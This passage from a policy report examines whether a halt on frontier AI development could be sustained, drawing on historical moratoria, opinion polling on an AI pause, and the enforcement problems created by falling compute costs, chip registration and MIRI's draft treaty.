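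| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Hazards better understood, or spread preventable | Mainly the scientists themselves | No expiry, but voluntary | Mostly ended after seven months | Safety rules remain |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A new federal policy | White House and health officials | Halt continues | Ended after 38 months | Second suspension ordered in May 2025 |
| German reactors, 2011 | Three months pass | Federal government, then parliament | Halt lapses | Phase-out law | No nuclear power plants |

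Recombinant DNA fits Barnett's first type and Germany fits his second. The other four don't fit either type well. The gain-of-function halt ended, but only after more than three years, and another has since begun. Wisconsin's moratorium lasted 20 years before the legislature repealed it, which is too long to count as a quick end. California's and the whaling commission's have lasted as long as many permanent bans, but both were open-ended from the first day rather than short pauses that were later extended.

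Barnett could reply that he defines an indefinite pause only as one that has no predictable end and delays the technology by more than ten years. Wisconsin's law would then probably qualify, along with California's. The classification would still hold, but it would be less useful as a warning because the second type would include halts that can end after an election.

How a halt ends is more informative than how long it lasts. No judge in any of the six cases announced that someone had passed a demanding factual test. The recombinant DNA halt ended when scientists agreed on precautions, and the gain-of-function halt ended when officials finished a review procedure. Wisconsin's ended because its opponents gained power. The whaling commission came closest to a scientific exit because the catch formula worked as intended, but its members still did not use it to set limits.

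In the halts that ended because their conditions were met, people could satisfy those conditions by holding meetings and writing rules. California and Wisconsin instead set conditions that depended on facts applicants could not easily change, such as a repository in another state or old water records from Arizona. The people with influence over the exit also had different goals. The biologists who stopped their own experiments wanted to restart them, and the NIH wanted to fund research. At the whaling commission, many voting governments opposed whaling under any conditions.

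These features tend to occur together, so the cases cannot show which matters most. People who want to resume an activity are likely both to seek control of the exit and to write a condition they can meet. A fixed date seems to have had little effect by itself. The whaling moratorium's 1990 deadline passed without a change in the limits, and Germany's three-month moratorium ended in a phase-out.

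Six cases are also very few. Four of the six halts, or the policies that replaced them, lasted more than ten years. Even if the six were a random sample of all moratoria, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share lasting that long would run from about 22 to 96 percent. The sample is far from random, since California, Wisconsin and whaling were included because their conditions proved hard to meet, and Barnett picked examples that illustrated his two types. Short moratoria that end on schedule, such as the many that American towns place on new building while they revise their planning rules, attract little attention outside the town.

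A moratorium's length does not show whether ending or keeping it was the right decision. The biologists who resumed recombinant DNA research in 1975 knew little about the danger, which turned out to be smaller than they had feared. The long moratoria on new nuclear plants and commercial whaling may have been right, since the United States still has no permanent disposal site for spent nuclear fuel and several whale populations have recovered.

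### Where AI differs

A legislature could leave a mining or reactor moratorium alone for decades without the halted activity becoming much easier or more powerful. The copper at Crandon is the same as in 1998, and a reactor is still a huge project that no one can build in secret. AI changes far faster. The 2023 open letter used GPT-4 as its limit, and within a few years free models were well ahead of it. An AI exit criterion that nobody revises could soon refer to the wrong systems or the wrong dangers.

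The gains from AI are also larger and harder to replace. Californians could burn gas, put up solar panels or buy power from a nuclear plant in Arizona, and most people had stopped needing whale oil long before 1982, so few voters felt a daily loss from either halt. If advanced AI would cure major diseases or make countries much richer, far more people would want the halt to end, and a quiet 50-year stalemate like California's would be less likely. Governments would also have a stronger reason to leave the agreement, as Japan left the whaling commission.

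*Pause For Thought* quotes Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, as predicting that lifting one would become a culture war, "almost totally divorced from the actual state of safety research". The whaling votes and Wisconsin's repeal both fit that prediction, but a wrong decision about AI would have worse consequences. Norway and Iceland went on whaling, but they killed few whales compared with past fleets, so the moratorium still largely achieved its purpose. A single country outside an AI halt could defeat the halt's purpose. Wisconsin's legislature dropped a safety test that nobody had passed, and the worst likely result is a poisoned river. If a legislature dropped a test for superintelligence, it might have no chance to restore it.

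## Public and political support during a halt lasting decades

About two-thirds of Americans say they would support a pause on the most advanced AI. If the exit criterion took 30 years to meet, voters would have to keep supporting the halt, or at least not turn against it, for that long. Polls taken before a halt give little idea of opinion in its third decade, so it helps to look at how people came to feel about other long restrictions.

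### Support as it stands

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that in 2025, 67 percent of American adults favoured a pause and 16 percent opposed it. The pause would cover AI that can outperform humans at most tasks and last until stronger regulations were in place. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about an immediate pause until safety is proven, just under two-thirds were in favour. The two pauses were about equally popular, even though a legislature could pass stronger regulations within a year and nobody may ever prove safety. Comparisons between surveys are rough, but people seem to respond much more to the idea of pausing than to the exit criterion.

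Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that likely voters preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe to no regulation, by 63 percent to 17. But they preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban, by 66 percent to 21. The survey described the standards as preventing AI from evading human control, so respondents could choose that protection without a ban. If nobody knows how to write such standards, that option isn't really available, and the 66 percent who chose it would have to choose a different policy.

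In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. If they can never show this, the condition is a permanent ban. Part of the gap between 82 and 21 percent comes from the question format, since people tend to agree with any reasonable statement put to them. But people also seem much more willing to support a condition than a prohibition, perhaps because few ask whether the condition can be met.

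Questions about superintelligence get similar answers. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58 percent of voters in a survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette opposed companies building superintelligence. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported a poll in which more than two-thirds of voters agreed with the Sanders–Casar proposal.

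Many more people want AI to slow down than want it to stop. Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 percent of adults held that view, including 54 percent of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, from February, put the figure at 63 percent. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September, was that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

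| Poll | Dates and sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025; 1,509 adults | Temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | Immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Ban until proved safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
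| AI Policy Institute | Same | Ban until proved safe, or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | Late September 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

The AP-NORC poll has the soundest method because it uses a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. The AI Policy Institute polled people who had signed up for online surveys. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the policy it asked about, and Verasight began its question by telling people that "some experts" had proposed the pause, which may have raised support.

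### Durations, costs and China

In 2023, about 60 percent of Americans supported the six-month pause proposed in the open letter, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Later survey questions describe pauses that last until some condition is met, so nobody knows how many of today's supporters imagine six months and how many imagine decades. Support has not fallen since the questions changed, but people have also become more worried about AI since 2023, which could hide a loss of support caused by the open-ended length.

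When pollsters mention a drawback, it is usually a mild one. Gallup found that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed. People who already think AI is moving too fast can easily accept slower progress. To measure support for a long halt, a pollster would have to ask about a drawback that people dislike, such as delayed treatments for dementia.

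Competition with China reduces support for caution, but not enough to reverse the majority. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, the share wanting the fastest possible development rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, after people considered the threat of Chinese leadership in AI, though half still wanted limits. In *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten voters chose careful development over racing to stay ahead of countries like China. In April 2026, a majority also preferred stricter rules when the question warned that the lead might go to China (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

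These answers are about rules, and a 30-year halt would give up far more than a lead in AI. Many respondents may also doubt that the United States has a lead to lose. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 36 percent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

The November elections showed wide opposition to data centres, but polls differ on how much AI itself mattered to voters. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Yet in a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, only 1 percent of voters named AI as the issue that drove their vote, the lowest figure for any issue. By contrast, *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

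Both figures can be right, because most voters can consider AI a major issue even if almost none put it first. Cygnal's figure seems to be the share who put AI first, whereas voters in NBC's poll could call several issues major, and NBC's question included data centres.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI decided votes in the 2026 midterms only in some local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gave anger over data centres more credit for Democratic victories than Hashim did. Hashim still expects the new Congress to pass strong AI legislation, because Democrats have large majorities and regard AI as a priority. That legislation may not include a halt. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, read the results as support for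 guardrails.

The votes on data centres are weak evidence of support for a halt on frontier AI. Mills reported that people who voted against data centres worried about electricity bills and water, and some in focus groups called the buildings "soulless". A town loses little by refusing a data centre, since the company will probably build it elsewhere and residents can keep using the same chatbots.

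### Why support might fade

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. Experts know about a problem before the public does. A dramatic event then alarms the public and sets off a burst of enthusiasm for solving it. People gradually learn what they would have to give up for a solution, many lose interest, and another issue takes its place. Downs thought this was especially likely when a problem does not hurt most people from day to day. The danger from superintelligence fits this description well, because nobody experiences it daily and a successful halt would prevent the events that could renew the alarm.

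Success also makes a halt look unnecessary. If governments stop superintelligence for 20 years and nothing terrible happens, some people will credit the halt and others will decide that the danger was never real. Nobody could check who was right, because that would require observing the same 20 years without the halt.

Another reason to expect support to fall comes from the political scientist Christopher Wlezien, who compared public opinion to a thermostat. In his model

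R = P* − P

where P* is how much of a policy the public wants, P is how much it has, and R is its demand for more. Polls about the pace of AI measure something close to R. With few rules in force, R is high even among people who want only moderate ones. Under a complete halt, P would be as high as it could go, and R would turn negative for anyone who had wanted less. The 66 percent who preferred standards to a ban might then tell pollsters that the government had gone too far, without having changed their minds.

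The electorate would change as well. After 30 years, every voter under 48 would have been a child or unborn when the halt began. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those over 65. If each generation kept its present views, future voters resembled today's youngest, and the survey's four age groups were equal in size, this share would fall from a little over 50 percent of all voters to the low 40s in 30 years.

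That calculation fails if people become more worried as they age, and one survey cannot separate the two explanations. Recent trends also count against it. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, most of all among young adults. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. But these people are reacting to the spread of AI, which a halt would slow.

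### Why support might harden

People tend to prefer an arrangement because it already exists. Voters who grew up under a halt might see superintelligence the way most people see human cloning, as something civilised countries don't do. Lifting the halt would then seem like the risky choice, even if a neutral observer would put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep it.

Research on policy feedback examines how laws change politics. Paul Pierson argued in 1993 that a policy can create its own defenders by giving people resources and reasons to organise. The standard example is Andrea Campbell's study of Social Security, the American state pension. Older Americans were not especially active in politics before the programme grew. Pensions gave them money, time and something to protect, and they became one of the country's most politically active groups.

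The workers and companies that an AI halt protected would defend it. Most other people, however, would receive nothing as tangible as the monthly payment Social Security sends its supporters. The main benefit of a halt would be preventing a catastrophe, and nobody could identify the people it had saved. A halt may therefore build strong support among the few who earn a living from it but weak support in the rest of the population.

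Downs observed that the agencies and programmes governments create during a period of alarm usually survive after the public has moved on. Most proposed AI halts would continue by default, so they could last a long time with very little active support, provided nobody felt strongly enough to repeal them.

### What happened under other long restrictions

Several American states have lifted or loosened bans on new nuclear plants. Wisconsin repealed its ban in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022, and Illinois partly lifted its ban in 2023 by allowing small reactors. The restrictions had lasted between 26 and 43 years. Some of these states had, like California, banned new plants until there was a permanent way to dispose of the waste. That condition was never met, but legislators removed or weakened it because they wanted low-carbon electricity, jobs and more generating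 capacity. National support for nuclear power also rose, from less than half of adults in 2016 to about six in ten in 2025.

Italy's experience with nuclear power shows how one event can revive public concern that had been fading for decades. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country soon closed its remaining reactors. By 2009, Silvio Berlusconi's government had passed a law to bring nuclear power back. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, about 94 percent of voters in a referendum rejected the plan. In 2025, Giorgia Meloni's government approved a new bill to allow reactors.

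Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants in 1990. It expired without a vote, and in 2003 voters rejected another by 58 percent to 42. After Fukushima they changed direction again, and in 2017 they accepted an energy law that bans new plants with no end date. Unlike the moratorium, this ban ends only if its opponents win a vote, and in 2025 the government asked parliament to lift it.

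These cases mostly fit the prediction that support for a halt fades, but it faded over decades and sometimes recovered suddenly. They may also make repeal look easier than it would be for AI. Few companies wanted to build reactors in the American states that lifted their bans, so many legislators could vote for repeal without approving a particular plant that might frighten their constituents. But someone who voted to end an AI halt would expect developers to start work at once.

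The American moratorium on nuclear weapons tests is the best evidence that a temporary halt can become a lasting one. The United States carried out its last explosive test in September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month moratorium, after which the law permitted a few more tests before a longer stop. President Clinton extended the moratorium instead. In 1999, the Senate refused to ratify a treaty banning all tests. George W. Bush also opposed the treaty, but he kept the moratorium.

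Most Americans rarely thought about the halt on nuclear testing, and it had no noticeable effect on their lives. The weapons laboratories might have led the opposition, but the government gave them billions of dollars a year for supercomputers, giant lasers and other ways to check old warheads without exploding them. Many scientists who would have worked on tests built careers on these methods instead. Governments could similarly pay frontier AI developers to do safety research during a halt, although the developers' shareholders would want far more than a laboratory's budget.

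The test moratorium also depends on what other countries do. In October 2025, after 33 years, President Trump reopened the question with a social media post calling for testing "on an equal basis" with rivals. His energy secretary said the tests then planned would not include nuclear explosions.

People had to put up with pandemic restrictions every day for months. Anna Petherick and colleagues studied surveys from 14 countries during 2020 and found that people gradually kept less distance but wore masks more. Distancing meant giving up friends, work and family visits, while wearing a mask was a small nuisance. Compliance therefore did not fall for every rule as time passed, and how much each rule burdened people seems to have mattered a great deal.

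### Legitimacy

A halt can be popular without being legitimate. It is legitimate when the people who lose by it accept that the authorities made the rule fairly and still have good reason for it, even if they would have voted against it. Most taxpayers see income tax this way. But a majority that loses nothing from an AI halt could support it for decades while patients, engineers and investors came to see it as unjust.

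Legitimacy matters because governments cannot watch everyone. Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents in the 1980s and found that people who regarded the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to obey the law, whatever they thought of their chances of getting caught. Under an AI halt, much would depend on whether engineers reported illegal training runs or quietly helped with them. A few thousand experts who thought the rule had become a pretence could weaken it more than millions of mildly dissatisfied voters.

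An exit criterion helps make a halt legitimate because the people who lose from it can see what would have to change for it to end. Those who lose an election usually accept the result because they can try to win the next one, and a researcher who disagrees with a halt can likewise try to meet the criterion. If nobody expects anyone to meet it, opponents lose that reason to be patient. Suppose a man with a slowly worsening disease accepts a pause because the government tells him it will end when AI is safe. If he learns 15 years later that the drafters never thought this possible, he will probably feel deceived, and he may also stop believing what they say about the danger.

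An openly permanent ban could be more legitimate than a pause that falsely promises to end. People accept laws against human cloning without expecting them to end, since nobody promised that they would. If a government is unsure whether a pause will end, it could say that the exit condition might take 50 years to meet or never be met, and report regularly on what researchers have learned. A government this open would probably win fewer votes at the start, because conditional pauses are much more popular than bans.

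Public support also depends on applying the rules fairly. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, had driven 260 miles during a lockdown he had helped design. Daily surveys recorded a sharp fall in confidence in the government among people in England, but no comparable fall in Scotland or Wales, which had their own governments and rules. A secret military exemption from an AI halt could have a similar effect if it became public.

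Swiss voters, by contrast, approved their country's Covid-19 law three times between June 2021 and June 2023, and support stayed between 60 and 62 percent. The votes gave opponents several chances to end the measures. The law's main provisions had end dates, so the government had to keep explaining why it still needed them.

American politicians would begin a halt with little public trust on AI. AP-NORC found that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Balara also reported little agreement on who should regulate AI. Many voters might therefore doubt an official's announcement that the exit criterion had been met, or that it had not.

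The 2025 superintelligence statement makes public support one of its exit conditions. Under its terms, fading support for the halt would be a partly legitimate reason to end it, though scientists would still have to agree that development was safe.

### Which prediction fits AI better

Support for an AI halt would more likely decay over several decades, though the law would probably outlast it. At first, people would keep the chatbots and tools they already used, and what they gave up would be about as hard to notice as what they give up by not testing nuclear weapons. Attention could then fade without much harm to the halt. But the losses would become visible if other countries went on developing AI, or if scientists could point to particular treatments that stronger systems would make possible. Support could then erode as it did for social distancing, and by that time many voters would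 not remember why the halt began.

A visible AI disaster could restore support quickly, as Fukushima did for nuclear bans in Italy and Switzerland. It could come only from permitted systems or from someone who broke the halt, and a disaster caused by a violation could also persuade people that the halt didn't work. If the halt held everywhere and the best permitted AI proved harmless, the halt would be more likely to harden into a permanent ban, because voters wouldn't see what benefits they were missing or see anyone else enjoying them.

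Repeated polling could show which process was under way. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) is a useful start because it measures support for slowing AI separately from support for banning advanced forms of it, using three statements for each that people rate from 1 to 7. But its ban score averages support for banning AI smarter than humans with support for banning robot sentience, so pollsters should also report the results for each statement.

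Pollsters should ask the same people the same questions every year, adding new young adults to the panel, so that researchers can tell whether support changed because people changed their minds or because the electorate changed. They should ask randomly assigned groups about halts of different lengths, such as six months, ten years, and "until experts agree it is safe, which may never happen". They should also ask whether respondents consider the decision fair, expect the exit criterion to be met, and would report a violation.

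A slow decline in public support for a halt would take years to detect. Between two separate surveys of 1,000 people each, chance alone can produce a difference of about four percentage points, so a decline of one point a year would be hard to detect for at least four years. Surveying the same people each time would help, because stable differences between individuals largely cancel out when each person's answers are compared over time.

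Researchers could study how support changes over time without waiting for a national halt. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of planned American data-centre expansion. Pollsters could start now in the places that voted in November and compare them for ten years with similar places that did not. If support falls mainly where a moratorium has raised taxes or led to job losses, those economic effects are causing the decline. If support lasts even there, voters may be more willing to live with a long halt than the history of nuclear power suggests.

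## Enforcing a halt as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve

A halt can keep public support, or at least remain law, and still stop working because the activity it forbids has become so cheap that regulators can't police it. Most proposed halts rely on a compute limit, which suits a time when a frontier model needs thousands of expensive chips. But developers keep finding methods that need less computation, and chipmakers keep lowering the price of computation.

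Better algorithms and cheaper chips weaken a limit on training in different ways. Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10^24 operations. Better algorithms let developers build a more capable model without breaking the law. Cheaper chips let more people afford an illegal run, though they don't change what a legal one can produce. A government can respond to better algorithms by lowering the limit, but as chips get cheaper it has to monitor more people.

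### How fast needs and prices are falling

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress both as the fall in computation needed for a given capability and as the rise in capability from a given amount of computation. Most published rates use the first measure. For several years the usual figure was a threefold fall each year, which came from Anson Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

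Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of about 10-fold a year in its newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16-fold to 60-fold a year among models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

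The ranges are this wide because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and because models reach top scores on each benchmark before anyone can follow a trend for long. Some evidence points to the lower end. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but did far better on a standard knowledge test. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates an efficiency gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

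Part of the measured gain comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation helps latecomers reach the present frontier with less compute, but it doesn't take anyone past it. MIRI's figure measures the rate of catching up, so it is more useful for estimating how soon a small group could copy today's best models than how soon it could build something stronger.

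Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that hardware performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. An older estimate was 30 percent. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new spending.

### The cost of training and the cost of use

A much-quoted figure from September 2026 is about the cost of *running* AI models. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

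The price of using a model can fall much faster than the cost of training one, because models get smaller, chips improve and sellers compete. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an estimate that tries to separate these causes. It considers only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and removes the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall in price, about 3-fold a year, is attributed to better algorithms.

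The gap between the computing needed to train a model and the computing needed to run it matters more for enforcement than either rate. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. (He works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about an indefinite pause.) To stop anyone from training a dangerous model, a government has to watch a modest number of large sites. Once the model exists, the government has to watch every small cluster that could run a copy. Models that are cheap to run can also become more capable under a training limit, because developers can improve a finished model's results by giving it more computing time, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

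### From a billion dollars to a million

Let C be the cost of a training run today. If the computation needed falls a-fold each year and the price of computation falls h-fold, then after t years the same capability costs

C / (ah)^t

With a = 3 and h = 1.4, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year, and a $1 billion run costs $1 million after about five years. If a halt lowered a to 1.3 and h to 1.1, the cost would fall 1.43-fold a year, and the drop to $1 million would take about 19 years. These slower rates are assumptions.

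| Yearly fall in computation needed | Yearly fall in its price | From $1 billion to $1 million | From $1 billion to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.49-fold | 2.6 years | 5 years |
| 3-fold | 1.4-fold | 4.8 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | None | 6.3 years | 13 years |
| 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 11.5 years | 23 years |
| 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold | 19.3 years | 39 years |
| 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold | 36.2 years | 72 years |

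The first row uses Epoch AI's best guesses. Only governments and a few dozen companies can afford $1 billion, while almost any company can afford $1 million, and $1,000 is the price of a home computer.

Algorithms matter much more than chip prices in this example. If chip prices stopped falling while algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, the drop to $1 million would take only a year and a half longer. If algorithmic improvement slowed to 1.3-fold a year while chip prices kept falling as before, it would take almost seven years longer. Governments can also stop people from buying chips at any price, which isn't included in the table. People who expect a halt to fail within a few years and people who think it could last for decades may agree about today's rates and disagree only about how much a halt would slow those rates.

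### How much algorithmic progress needs large experiments

A compute limit might itself slow algorithmic progress if that progress requires large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. The improvements they tested gave a combined gain of less than 10-fold. They estimated from other research that the improvements they didn't test gave less than another 10-fold.

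Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching a low standard of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. They then extrapolated to the computation typical of notable models in 2023, and attributed 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data.

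This suggests that a halt on large runs would slow algorithmic progress considerably. A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year, whereas a 100-fold gain over the same period, the largest found for small models, is about 1.5-fold a year, fairly close to the 1.3-fold in the example.

However, they extrapolated very far, from experiments that used at most about 10^18 operations to 10^23. They also measured little of the gain from better data or from the later stages of training, where developers now put much of their effort. Epoch AI points out that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data could explain.

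In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett listed 36 improvements that went into the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing it took to develop each one. If a regulator had limited each inventor to eight H100 chips, or to the computation that trained GPT-2 in 2019, about half of the improvements would still have been possible. The inventors of the transformer trained their models on a single machine with eight chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

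His figures omit unpublished failed experiments, so the true requirements may have been higher, but researchers with little computing would use it more carefully. The computing used to develop each new improvement was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical improvement would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and a cap would restrict this research much more.

The two studies are compatible because researchers can invent a method before they learn how useful it is. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that makes training twice as efficient at 10^15 operations and 1,000 times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher with eight chips would see only the twofold gain. Many other ideas help small models but stop helping once a model is large. During a halt, researchers could therefore accumulate promising methods without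 knowing which ones work at scale. The first developer to train a large model again, legally or not, would find out, which adds to the overhang.

AI systems could also do some of the research, since most proposals would let people keep running existing models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates whether research labour can replace computing power. In its main model, labour can do so, and many automated researchers could therefore speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. But in a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour achieves very little without more chips. A rate near 1.3-fold therefore looks plausible for a halt that prevents both large runs and automated research, but optimistic for one that only caps compute.

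### Lowering the limit

To hold capability steady, a regulator has to lower the compute limit as fast as methods improve. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would initially prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 would have to hand over the code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the draft would already forbid a run that large. The Sanders–Casar pause starts ten times higher, at 10^25.

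If methods improved 3-fold a year, a regulator holding capability steady would have to cut the limit from 10^24 to 10^22 in a little over four years. At 1.3-fold a year, the same reduction would take almost 18 years. Each cut would outlaw runs that were legal the year before, and as the limit fell, more of those runs would belong to universities and small companies.

Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. Because the treaty itself continues by default, a deadlock between the two governments would leave the halt in force with a limit that grew weaker every year.

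### Registering chips and controlling factories

The draft would also require any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared site open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and would update the register every 90 days. Even broken chips would count until inspectors had certified their destruction. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an unregistered cluster of legal size could do small experiments but could hardly finish a prohibited run.

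Only very large clusters are easy to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Yet at the speeds they assume, 1,000 H100s could reach the prohibited level in 12 days, and 100 could in about four months. In addition to satellites and electricity records, governments would need sales records, inspections, and employees willing to report what they saw.

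The permitted cluster would have to shrink along with the permitted run. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year, the limit would fall from today's 16 chips to one in two and a half years; at 1.3-fold a year, this would take more than ten years. Delaying a halt would also make it harder to enforce, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's count. A register that covered 99 percent of a much larger stock might still miss enough chips for a dangerous run.

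Inspectors would then have to check that registered chips were running old models and not training new ones. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables would help prevent it. Scher and colleagues think that tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips might take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, or owners would have to switch the chips off. Peter Barnett calls switching them off a last resort, because the public would also lose existing AI.

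New chips are much easier to track than old ones because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and it probably has only two or three plants for the generation of technology that most AI chips use. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Under the draft, monitors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production.

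Chips last only a few years in typical use, so whoever controls the factories would gradually control most of the world's stock. This approach depends on the supply chain staying narrow, but China is building its own. It also depends on Taiwan, which could not easily sign a treaty led by China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear plants.

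### Restricting research

Limits on training runs and chips cannot hold for long if anyone may publish a method that makes them obsolete. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary here. Their draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose systems, more efficient AI chips, and methods for training one model across many small sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

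The number of people governments would need to watch depends on how much research they want to prevent. The draft estimates that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, and that a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Around 70,000 people attend the top conferences, and millions know the basics. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. They could also pay researchers to do other work, as a centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

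Watching a few thousand specialists might be enough to prevent steady progress, which takes many people and many experiments. It would be less effective against a single large advance. The transformer cut the computation needed to about a seventh, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress, and another advance of that size might come with little warning. A method outside present-day machine learning could need so few chips that limits on compute would hardly matter.

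One of the draft's precedents is discouraging, because the United States controlled encryption software like a weapon until 1996 and programmers abroad had strong encryption anyway. Peter Barnett thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments can at least try to collect chips that have spread too widely.

### Models already in circulation

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI, using its own index of capabilities, found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

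A worldwide halt could prevent the next large open-weight model but could not recall existing ones. The weights of the top open models take up around a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone. If a halt began now, people everywhere would still have open models roughly as capable as those of late 2026. MIRI's draft leaves those models in circulation and limits only how much further anyone may train them.

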